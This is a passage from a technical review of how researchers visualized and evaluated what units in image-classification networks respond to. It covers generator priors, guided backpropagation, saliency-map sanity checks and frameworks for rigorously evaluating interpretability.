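They compared their method with an earlier one, HOGgle, on a hand-designed image description called HOG, which records the directions of edges in small cells. Averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, the error was 36.6% for their method and 60.1% for HOGgle. (The 2014 version reports 28.1% and 66.2%.) The measure favours their method, since their search minimizes this error directly, whereas HOGgle learns to predict the original image. But this did not guarantee a lower error, because HOGgle's developers had tried a similar direct search and found it no better than HOGgle.

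For AlexNet, the error could be kept between 10% and 20% even in the deepest layers if regularization was weak. To test whether errors of this size mattered, Mahendran and Vedaldi checked whether the network gave each reconstruction the same class label as the original photograph. With a suitable C for each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases.

Reconstruction error and class agreement test faithfulness, or whether the network responds to the reconstruction as it does to the original. They cannot show that a prior is good. Regularization makes the error harder to reduce, so judging by error alone would generally favour the noisiest image. Class agreement is also insufficient, because the fooling images of 2014 had shown that a network can confidently label an image that people find unrecognizable.

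Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore assessed naturalness separately. They measured how often brightness changes of each size occurred in the reconstructions and compared the results with the original photographs. Reconstructions from shallow layers matched best with a little regularization, and those from intermediate layers with more. This method can be used to choose a prior's strength without judging any picture by eye, although they varied only C and not β. For the deepest layers, the results were too similar across settings to choose between them.

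For those layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi relied on human judgments. They reconstructed 25 photographs from four layers of AlexNet, using no, weak (C = 100) or strong (C = 1) regularization. Thirteen subjects, all unfamiliar with this line of research and some with computer vision altogether, compared pairs of reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". The researchers randomized the order for each subject and discarded everyone's first five votes as practice.

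Subjects preferred at least some regularization in all four layers, and they strongly preferred the strong setting for very deep layers, so Mahendran and Vedaldi used C = 1 for the deepest ones. This was a clear improvement on the 2015 search through 300 combinations, which only the researchers had judged. But subjects chose the image that seemed easier to understand, and they could have misunderstood it. Since every reconstruction had a source photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi could have asked subjects to name the object or pick the source from several photographs, and counted the mistakes. The experiment also tested only reconstructions of whole codes, so it is indirect evidence about pictures of single units.

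Unlike Yosinski and colleagues, Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to avoid picking out the meaningful units, so they showed the first few filters of each layer. The patterns were complex, and some suggested objects or parts of objects, but most had no clear meaning. These pictures made individual units look much less meaningful than the hand-picked figures of 2015 had, although they used a similar kind of prior.

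### Starting from averaged photographs

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* used real photographs in its search for images that activate a unit. A "grocery store" unit has to respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront, and a single synthesized image may mix fragments of the two. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune therefore sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups according to their activations in a late layer. For each group, they averaged the 15 most central photographs and started the search from the blurry result.

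The images had more natural colours and more coherent layouts, and different starting points produced different views of a class. The group called their comparison with earlier methods "a subjective judgement", but made it on classes that earlier papers had already shown rather than on their own best examples. They had also tried averaging 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs, and chose to average 15 because that worked best.

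A starting image can add content to the result. In one case, the average of 15 "milk can" photographs contained a blurry brown surface, which the search turned into a table. The picture alone does not show whether the unit responds to tables. In other cases, the search replaced the content of the starting image. For example, a search for the "ostrich" unit still produced ostriches when it started from an average of photographs of wild dogs, cows and giraffes.

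### Searching a generator's code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the hand-written prior with a learned one in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, and searched by changing that list instead of the pixels directly.

The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations those photographs produced in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Comparing images pixel by pixel penalizes a generator for putting a blade of grass slightly out of place, which no viewer would notice, so they added two more goals. The generated image had to produce activations similar to the original's in a network. It also had to look real enough to fool a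 discriminator, another network that was learning to tell generated images from real ones.

For the pictures of units, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator trained on CaffeNet's sixth layer, whose code has 4,096 numbers, compared with more than 150,000 colour values in the image. They looked for the code

y* = arg max a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G(y) is the image that the generator paints from the code y, a is the activation of the chosen unit, and λ is 0.005. The gradient runs back from the unit to the image and then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. After running real photographs through CaffeNet, the group also limited each number in the code to its usual range, which made the images much better.

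The results included images of lamps, birds and lipsticks that could almost pass for photographs. The group concluded that even a classifier's last layer captures an object's overall form and much fine detail, contrary to what they had suspected from the fooling images two years earlier.

They tried random settings for λ, the number of steps and the step size, and kept those that gave the "highest quality images". They chose the sixth layer's code for the same reason. They wrote that there is "no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability", but that this was no reason to stop improving the pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi's small study shows that at least some measurement was possible.

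The group also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. One of the paper's conference reviewers, in comments published by NIPS (2016), asked why recognizability should then count as progress. The reviewer added that the images from the 2013 Oxford paper, which used a weaker prior, might excite the units more, and that the group's reply had not addressed this. Another reviewer was "amazed by the quality" of the images but was not sure that people could learn more from them than from the photographs that excite a unit most, and found the pictures of intermediate layers no easier to interpret than earlier ones. A third thought the images looked "fantastic" and recommended publication "without question".

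### Content from the unit or from the generator

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, "we can be more confident" that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, where lawn mowers usually appear on grass, may add grass whether or not the unit responds to it.

The two-pixel unit from the previous section, with activation 3x₁ − x₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose the right pixel is half as bright as the left in every training photograph, so the generator has learned to produce only images of the form (y, y/2). The activation is then 2.5y, and if y cannot exceed 2, the search returns (2, 1) with an activation of 5. This image has light on the right pixel, although removing it would raise the activation to 6. The search cannot find (2, 0) because the generator cannot produce it. The real generator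 has 4,096 numbers to vary instead of one, so it can produce far more kinds of image, but whether it can separate a particular object from its usual surroundings has to be tested.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training three new networks, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered versions of the same photographs. For the first network, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then made pictures for both sets of classes in each network, using their earlier generator, which had learned only from normal photographs.

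The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes mostly looked normal. If the generator imposed natural colours on everything, the pictures for units trained on swapped colours would have had natural colours too. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the coherent structure, natural colour and sharpness of their pictures do not come from the prior alone.

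That conclusion is sound, but the test is too easy to settle the objection. A network must use colour to tell an ordinary bird from the same bird in swapped colours, so its units respond unusually strongly to the wrong colours. The experiment shows that the generator will produce something unnatural when a unit responds strongly to it. The grass raises a different possibility, that colour makes little difference to the unit's response and the generator supplies the usual colour. The group could have tested this by training a network on photographs with randomly swapped colour channels, so that colour was of little use for telling classes apart. If the pictures still had natural colours, the colours would probably have come from the generator.

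Another experiment in the supplement changed the network's training classes. For some classes, the generator did not produce a standard view of the object, such as a whole school bus with its wheels and windows. The group moved the standard-view photographs from five of these classes into five new classes and trained a network on the result. For the new classes' units, the generator produced standard views, including an Irish terrier standing on its feet. Since the generator had not changed, the difference must have come from the units.

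The group also counted the standard views in the original training photographs. Standard views made up 2% to 18% of the photographs in the five difficult classes, and 19% to 49% in five classes whose pictures did show a standard view. This suggests that the pictures follow the mix of photographs a unit learned from, although the two ranges nearly meet, with cups at 18% and joysticks at 19%. As in the test with altered photographs, the researchers themselves judged the pictures.

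They also searched the training photographs of the same class for the closest match to each synthesized image, comparing pixels and the activations of all eight layers, and found no sign of copying. But a generator can add details such as grass without copying them from any one photograph.

The generator handled the faces of people and animals badly. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* acknowledges that, for several hidden units, the generator failed to show animal faces well, whereas the older method with hand-written priors did better. A learned prior can therefore hide features that a unit responds to, as well as add features that it does not respond to. The pictures also became less realistic for GoogLeNet and for ResNet, a still deeper network, even though both classify photographs more accurately than CaffeNet. The group suspected that the generator suited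 CaffeNet because it had learned from that network's activations. They could not rule out that greater depth makes the search harder, but under either explanation a clearer picture does not mean that a network has learned a clearer concept.

One of the group's findings remains open to the objection. They compared their pictures with the crowd workers' labels for the scene network of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, and the two mostly agreed. For a unit that the workers had linked to television screens, the generated pictures showed people on the screens, which the group took as additional information about the unit. But real televisions often show people, so the generator may have added them regardless of what the unit responds to. Comparing the unit's activation for a screen showing a face with its activation for a screen showing a landscape would have helped to decide between these explanations.

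Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey describes another case, in which the group did make such a comparison. They synthesized images that would make a captioning system output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches but no birds, even though the generator had seen ImageNet's many bird photographs and could easily have added some. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the system still reported a bird. The synthesized images had revealed a mistake the researchers did not expect, and the edited photograph confirmed it. This is only one example, but it is better evidence for the method than the realism of its images.

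### Weak and strong priors in 2017

By November 2017, researchers had tried so many priors that *Feature Visualization*, by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, arranged them on a spectrum. It runs from searching with no prior, which returns noise, to looking through existing photographs. Methods closer to the photographs produce more realistic images, but those images are more likely to include things that merely appear alongside what the unit responds to.

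| Kind of prior | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalties, such as blur and total variation | Suppress fine patterns | Suppress real edges too |
| Robustness to transformations, such as jitter | Keep only patterns that still excite the unit after small shifts, rotations or changes of size | Usually need a frequency penalty as well |
| Learned priors, such as a generator | Keep the search close to realistic images | Unclear what came from the network and what from the prior |

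Making the pictures look better could not settle how to evaluate them, because a perfect generator would return something close to a photograph of the object, and a researcher who already has the photographs would gain little from it. The 2019 survey notes that the generator's images do look much like the nine photographs that most strongly activate a unit.

Olah and colleagues chose weaker regularization for their own images. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at each of 2,560 steps. The search changed the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image rather than individual pixels, with the patterns scaled so that fine ones had no advantage over coarse ones. In principle, searching this way affects only the route of the search and not which image is best, but it reduced fine noise even with every other regularizer switched off. The article leaves open whether the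 method is a faster search or another prior.

Like the earlier papers, the article compares methods by how their images look. It reports that the new images "seem a lot better" and adds that fair comparisons are difficult because each method has its own settings. An appendix shows every channel in GoogLeNet, so readers can see the unattractive images as well. Olah and colleagues also found that random directions often seem meaningful, though less often than units do. However, they hand-picked the random directions they displayed, so readers cannot check this difference.

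They also used photographs to test what the generated images suggested. One GoogLeNet unit produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they searched for several images at once and rewarded differences among them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. If the unit responds to fur rather than heads, it should also respond to similar textures on other objects, and one of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The article warns that rewarding differences can make unrelated details, such as eyes, appear in the images, and looking at real photographs guards against this. The article describes such checks for only a few units, and experimenters only began in 2020 to ask people who had not made the images to predict which photographs would excite a unit.

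## Guided backpropagation 2014, cleaner pictures and what later tests found

Because a projection starts from a photograph, viewers can easily mistake content from the photograph for information about the network. The inventors of guided backpropagation preferred it largely because its projections were unusually clean. Between 2015 and 2018, four groups tested methods of this kind by criteria other than how the pictures looked, and three concluded that the clean pictures depend much more on the photograph than on the unit or the training they are supposed to explain.

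### Saliency maps and a localization test

The saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* ranks the pixels of a photograph by how strongly a slight change in each would affect the score S of a chosen class. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the sizes of the weights would give this ranking. For a deep network, the gradient at the photograph takes the place of the weights. Each pixel has three colour values, so the Oxford group took the largest of the three gradients, ignoring signs:

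M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

If a pixel's gradients for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, its value on the map is 0.7. The map does not show whether more green would raise or lower the score.

The group printed maps for randomly selected test photographs. They also tested the maps externally by entering the localization task of the 2013 ImageNet contest, which required entrants to name the object and draw a box around it. They sampled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels on each map and the background's colours from the bottom 30%. A standard segmentation program then divided the photograph into object and background, and the box enclosed the largest connected piece of the object.

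Their top-5 localization error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained for the task. The Oxford network had learned only from class labels, but the group's entry from the year before, which had learned from object locations, had a higher error of 50.0%. The measure also counts a photograph as an error when the class is wrong. Since the network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation photographs, misplaced boxes probably account for only about 29 of the 46.4 points.

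This result does not depend on whether anyone likes the look of the maps. But it measures how well the maps locate the object, and the network may have used other parts of the image. If a network recognizes lawn mowers partly by the grass, a faithful map should highlight the grass, and the resulting box would be too large.

### Three rules at the rectifier

The Oxford group also confirmed that the gradient and the deconvnet differ only at the rectifier, max(0, x). (AlexNet also has normalization layers, which the two methods can treat differently, but this has little effect on the pictures.)

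Let x be the number that entered a rectifier when the network processed the photograph, and let r be the signal that returns to it from the layer above. The gradient passes r on if x was positive. The deconvnet passes r on if r itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed applying both conditions, and called the result guided backpropagation. For three units, the rules give:

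| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Returning signal r | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 1 was active and reduced the activation of the target, the unit that the picture is meant to explain. The gradient includes this negative effect, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard it. Unit 2 was inactive, so a slight change to its input would have had no effect, but the deconvnet passes its signal back anyway. Unit 3 was active and raised the target's activation, and it is the only unit whose signal all three methods pass back.

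Guided backpropagation therefore hides inhibition. Suppose the brightness values of two pixels each pass through their own rectifier, and a target unit then subtracts the right result from the left. For brightness values (3, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), which correctly shows that light on the right pixel reduces the activation. Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), as if the right pixel had no effect.

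### Sharper and cleaner

Springenberg and colleagues looked for a new rule because most of their paper is about networks without pooling layers, and the deconvnet relies on switches that record where each pooling maximum was. Without switches, the deconvnet still gave readable patterns for the first few layers of their ImageNet network, but no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked "remarkably well" for those higher layers, and the group suggested that the pattern of active units takes the place of the switches.

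To compare guided backpropagation directly with the deconvnet, "Striving for Simplicity" added pooling to its trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches to use. It reported a "striking difference in image quality" in the highest layers. Because adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, the paper repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, which had been trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave "cleaner" pictures, and the paper's conclusion calls them "sharper" than those of earlier methods.

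This is a fair control, but Springenberg and colleagues still compared the pictures by eye. They also called the new reconstructions "significantly more accurate" without measuring accuracy. They tested the networks much more strictly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, replacing one network's pooling layers with convolutional layers reduced its error from 9.74% to 9.08%. Because this also made the network larger, they trained another with both the extra layers and the pooling, and its error was 9.31%. The pictures had a smaller role, since they wanted only a "first impression" of what a network without pooling had learned. They presented the paper in the workshop track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2015.

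### Destroying the regions a map ranks highest

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) reported an early numerical test of such pictures in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet asked how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. A heatmap is any picture that scores each pixel's importance to a classification.

Their method, region perturbation, divides a photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranks them by the heatmap. It fills the top square with random colours, runs the network again, and continues down the ranking for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. If the heatmap has found what matters, the class score f should fall quickly. The summary measure is the average fall over all steps, including the untouched image:

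A = [Σ f(x₀) − f(xₖ)] / (L + 1), for k = 0, 1, …, L

Here xₖ is the image after k squares are replaced, and L is the total number of squares replaced. Suppose the score starts at 10 and two squares are replaced. If following one heatmap's order lowers the score to 6 and then 5, A is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3. If a second heatmap ranks the less important of the same two squares first, so that the score falls to 9 and then 5, A is (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.

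Samek and colleagues compared the gradient, the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which one of them, Sebastian Bach, had introduced with others. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer according to their contributions, keeping the total the same down to the pixels. The group used 5,040 images from each of three collections (ImageNet and two sets of scenes) and repeated the random filling ten times.

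LRP produced the largest average fall on all three collections, and the deconvnet came second, well ahead of a random order. The gradient came last of the three methods, and on one of the scene collections it did worse than the random order. The group had an interest in LRP, but used its published settings without tuning them for this test.

The comparison did not include guided backpropagation, but the deconvnet's result is relevant because the two methods share a rule. It shows that a deconvnet picture highlights places that matter for the classification. However, a random order is easy to beat, because noise over a plain sky probably destroys less information than noise over a dog's face. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, might have beaten it too. Including one would have shown how much of the deconvnet's advantage came from the network.

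The gradient's poor result also needs careful interpretation, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas the test replaces whole squares. Samek and colleagues accept that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem. The test's squares of random colour are also unlike anything in the training photographs, as were Zeiler and Fergus's grey squares.

The group's second measure, the size of the compressed heatmap file, was closer to visual judgment. They argued that a good heatmap should highlight only the relevant regions and therefore compress well. For ImageNet, the average file was 177 kilobytes for the gradient, 164 for the deconvnet and 154 for LRP. File size measures how clean a picture is but not how faithful it is, since a blank picture would have the smallest file.

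### Changing the unit and keeping the photograph

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether a projection depends on the unit it is supposed to explain. The method computes a projection from the starting signal, which selects the unit, and from what it recorded while the network processed the photograph (the pooling switches, the list of active units, or both). Researchers usually pick a photograph because it excites the unit, so the projection could suit the unit even if the starting signal had no influence on the projection.

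Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the records from one photograph and changed the starting signal. They projected the most active unit, then another unit chosen at random, then a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deeper layers, whether they used the deconvnet, the gradient, or a hybrid of the two that follows the same rectifier rule as guided backpropagation. They concluded that such pictures are poor descriptions of individual units. Activation maximization avoids this problem because it doesn't use records from a photograph.

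They also tested what makes the pictures sharp by building eight versions of the backward pass, one for each combination of three components: the switches, the list of active units, and the deconvnet's rule of passing back only positive signals. The edges of the object appeared only in versions with the deconvnet's rule. The list of active units made the result much crisper, and the switches added a little more. The improvement that Springenberg and colleagues had seen therefore came from the backward rule and was not evidence that the picture described the unit better.

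Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the switches and lists of active units to the phase of a Fourier transform. The transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, and the phase gives the position. If someone replaces all the strengths with random numbers but keeps the positions, the outlines of the original image remain visible. Switches and lists of active units also record where things are in the photograph, which is enough to redraw its outlines whatever the starting signal.

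Most of this evidence is visual and comes from a few representative photographs, with more in a supplement. But Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how well the maps locate objects. They used 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the main object, passed each map to a segmentation program, and computed the intersection over union between the program's segmentation and the outline. As a baseline, they gave the program the same blurred blob for every photograph.

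| Map given to the program | IoU with AlexNet | IoU with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07% | 56.33% |
| Hybrid, same rule as guided backpropagation | 55.57% | 56.25% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 48.16% |
| Fixed blob, no network | 46.27% | 46.27% |

Guided backpropagation produced much sharper pictures than the gradient but located objects no better. The deconvnet's pictures also looked sharper than the gradient's, but they located objects only slightly better than the blob did. The blob's score also helps in judging the Oxford group's localization result, because it shows how well a segmentation program can do with hardly any information. The gradient still scored about 10 points higher than the blob, so its maps did carry information about where the object was.

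### A cat from random weights

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offered a mathematical reason for the clean pictures. They analysed an untrained network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a rectifier and an output layer. They proved that if the convolutional layer has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input photograph, whichever class the researcher selects.

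An example with two-pixel patches shows why. Suppose there are eight filters of equal strength that point in evenly spaced directions, starting with (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The patch (2, 0) activates three of them: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). If the returning signal is 1 at each active filter, guided backpropagation adds up the three filters and gets (2.4, 0), which is the patch at a different strength. The patch (1, 1) activates (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), which add up to (1.7, 1.7), again a scaled copy of the patch. These filters are untrained, so adding up the filters that match a patch is enough to redraw it, even when they have learned nothing.

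For filters w whose entries follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation c, the general result is

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

The left side is the average of all the filters, counting those that patch y doesn't activate as zero. The right side is a rescaled copy of the patch.

Like guided backpropagation, the gradient uses only the active filters, but it multiplies them by output weights that are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet keeps only positive signals but ignores which filters were active, so in this network its filters average to zero. With max-pooling, the switches mostly point to active units, so a deconvnet that uses them also reconstructs the photograph, though less accurately.

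Experiments by Nie and colleagues agreed with the theory. They gave a photograph of a tabby cat to an untrained network with 256 filters. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. After they added a pooling layer, the deconvnet also produced a cat. In an untrained VGG-16, a much deeper network, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the cat in fine detail. Small filters also matter, because a few hundred filters can cover the possible directions of a small patch far better than those of a whole photograph. All three methods produced only noise in an untrained network with 4,096 units that each took in the entire image.

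Trained networks are harder to analyse. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph in these networks, because trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. To explain why the class makes no difference, they point out that the weights leading to different units in a later layer have almost identical histograms. This argument is not strict, because the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but lead to units that respond to opposite things.

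For trained networks, the evidence therefore comes mainly from experiments. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues made pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also changed a panda photograph very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures barely changed.

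These results show that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the class, but they do not show that the gradient highlights the right pixels. Two unrelated noise patterns with a norm of 1 are about 1.41 apart, so noise alone can produce a large distance. The gradient also had a larger distance than guided backpropagation in an untrained network, where there is nothing correct to highlight. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change in gradient maps when they switched units, which seems to conflict with these results. The explanation may be that the individual dots in a map can change completely while the dots as a group stay on the object.

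### Randomizing the weights and the labels

The best-known test came later that year, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed that any explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned, and also if the network is trained on meaningless labels.

For the first test, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. In Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they did this in 17 stages and made a new map after each one. They compared the new maps with the originals by eye and by several measures, including rank correlation, which is high when the pixels rank in a similar order in both maps.

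The gradient map changed substantially, as did the map from GradCAM, a method that combines the channels of the last convolutional layer according to their effect on the class score. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation showed no change "regardless of model degradation". The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation picture.

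For the second test, they shuffled the labels of MNIST and of Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. The gradient and GradCAM maps again differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation pictures also changed this time, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

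Some methods were harder to classify, including several that multiply the gradient by the image or do something close to it. If five pixels of a digit have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and a network with random weights has the gradients 0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 0.9, the products are 0, 0, 0.5, −0.2, 0. The digit's shape appears even though the gradients are meaningless. In the tests with random weights, maps from these methods still looked like the originals, and were also similar by rank correlation if signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Whether these methods pass the test therefore depends on whether a user cares about the signs.

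Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to edge detectors, which need neither a network nor training data. They also showed how edges can appear in a true gradient. In a network with one small filter followed by a rectifier and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. These units are all in the same state across a plain area, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge only some are active, so the gradient changes and the edge becomes visible, even if the filter is random. A picture that follows the outline of a bird is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about birds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, later described guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector that had looked groundbreaking when it appeared.

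The claim that guided backpropagation shows "no change" is probably too strong. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that the untrained network's picture reproduced the whole photograph, while the trained network's left parts out. Randomizing the first layer alone made the picture blurry, but randomizing only the layers after the convolutional ones hardly changed it. This suggests that guided backpropagation reflects what the convolutional layers have learned to ignore, but very little of how the later layers turn the remaining information into a class.

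A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for finding faults in a trained network, because its picture could look the same with or without the fault. A method can pass them and still explain nothing. For example, a picture that showed the network's weights as coloured dots would change completely when the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a first check, not a verdict on existing methods.

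### Two objects in one image

The main objection to the tests is that when a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may give similar maps even when the method is sound. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. It proposed artificial tasks with known right answers, using images that contain, for example, a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit, another the shape, and a third had random weights.

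On these images, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for the random network. Both methods passed, and the paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer either.

This is good evidence against the view that guided backpropagation is only an edge detector, because an edge detector would have outlined both objects in every case. A network trained to classify digits can discard the shape in its early layers, and guided backpropagation then redraws what remains. The result does not contradict the earlier findings about classes and units, because this experiment compared different networks, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi, and Nie and colleagues, compared different units within one network. A guided backpropagation picture may help show which part of an image a network discards, but it probably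 will not show why the network scored one class higher than another or what one unit responds to.

Researchers have continued to use the randomization tests despite this objection. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to networks that locate objects as well as classify them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the first on maps from a newer kind of classifier, which processes an image as a set of patches. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized, and the paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Checking whether they mark the right regions requires images for which those regions are known, like those with a digit and a shape.

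## The calls for rigorous evaluation, 2016–2017

In 2015, Samek and colleagues asked how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. Over the next two years, other researchers asked a similar question about interpretability research in general. They were only slightly concerned with pictures of network units, if at all, but their arguments help determine what evidence such pictures need.

### Five aims behind one word

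Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton argued that people ask for an interpretation when accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about. They may want to trust the model, find possible causes that scientists can test, know whether the model will still work when conditions change, get information for their own decisions, or check that its decisions are fair.

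These aims require different evidence. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated the asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed treatment, those patients would get less of it, and the predictions would no longer hold. An interpretation that revealed that the model could fail under new conditions should make doctors trust it less.

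Pictures of units could serve only some of these aims. The arms on Google's synthesized dumbbells suggest that the network might fail on a dumbbell lying on the floor. A recognizable picture of a gorilla may increase a viewer's trust in a network but contain no information about the network's mistakes. Lipton proposed that anyone who claims interpretability should choose a specific meaning for it and show evidence that the method achieves it.

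Lipton also distinguished transparency from post-hoc interpretation. A model is transparent if people understand how it works, for example because they can say what each of its parts represents. A post-hoc interpretation extracts useful information from a trained model but doesn't have to show how the model works. Lipton classed visualization as post-hoc, as a way to find out "qualitatively what a model has learned", and gave the *Inceptionism* pictures and Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions as examples. He explicitly warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

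Pictures of units partly fit both of Lipton's groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Lipton accepts that the division is not absolute. Researchers make the pictures after training but use them to say what individual parts of the network represent, which is a claim about transparency. A post-hoc explanation can be useful even if the model works in some other way, but the label "grass" is wrong if Zeiler and Fergus's grass channel actually responds to any green texture.

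Lipton's main worry about post-hoc methods was that researchers might, "deliberately or not", tune them to produce "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton compared this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as leadership when the real reason was discrimination. Lipton did not accuse the vision researchers of this, but the warning applies to anyone who adjusts a regularizer until the pictures look right, because they are tuning an explanation to please its audience.

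### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed ways to collect the missing evidence. Their paper, first titled *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, is better known by the title of its revised version, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. According to them, researchers commonly either showed that a system was useful and concluded that it must be interpretable, or declared a type of model interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model of that type. They wrote that both approaches rely largely on "you'll know it when you see it".

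The complaint was about interpretable machine learning in general. The examples were lists of if-then rules and sparse linear models, which use only a few inputs, and the references include none of the early papers on pictures of network units. In *When do we need interpretability?*, an early response on a statistics blog, Peng (2017) also took the complaint to be about which models people find interpretable.

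Doshi-Velez and Kim called such judgments reasonable, because an explanation that seems right to people has passed a first test with the right subjects. But they objected that this test leaves too many questions open, such as whether a model that uses few inputs is more interpretable than one that reasons from a few typical cases. They proposed three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation measures whether an explanation helps people do a real job. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenter has doctors make diagnoses with it. A useful comparison is how much human-written explanations help with the same job.

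Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that people without special training can do. In forward simulation, subjects see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a forced choice, they see two explanations and pick the one they think is better.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher computes a score that stands in for an explanation's quality, such as the number of inputs a linear model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the score, but also allowed it for methods that are "not yet mature".

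### Where choosing by eye falls short

If a researcher synthesizes several candidate images for a unit and publishes the one that looks clearest, that choice does not meet the requirements of any of the three levels.

| Level | What it requires | What the researcher has |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | A real job, people who do it, and a measured result | No job and no result |
| Human-grounded | Human subjects and a task designed to rule out other explanations for the result | One subject, who made the images and knows which unit they are for |
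| Functionally grounded | A formal score, preferably one that experiments with people have validated | No score |

Application-grounded evaluation measures what domain experts achieve with an explanation. Vision researchers' approval of a visualization is therefore not enough, even if they count as domain experts because they are its intended users. Zeiler and Fergus came closest to this kind of evaluation when they used their visualizations to redesign AlexNet.

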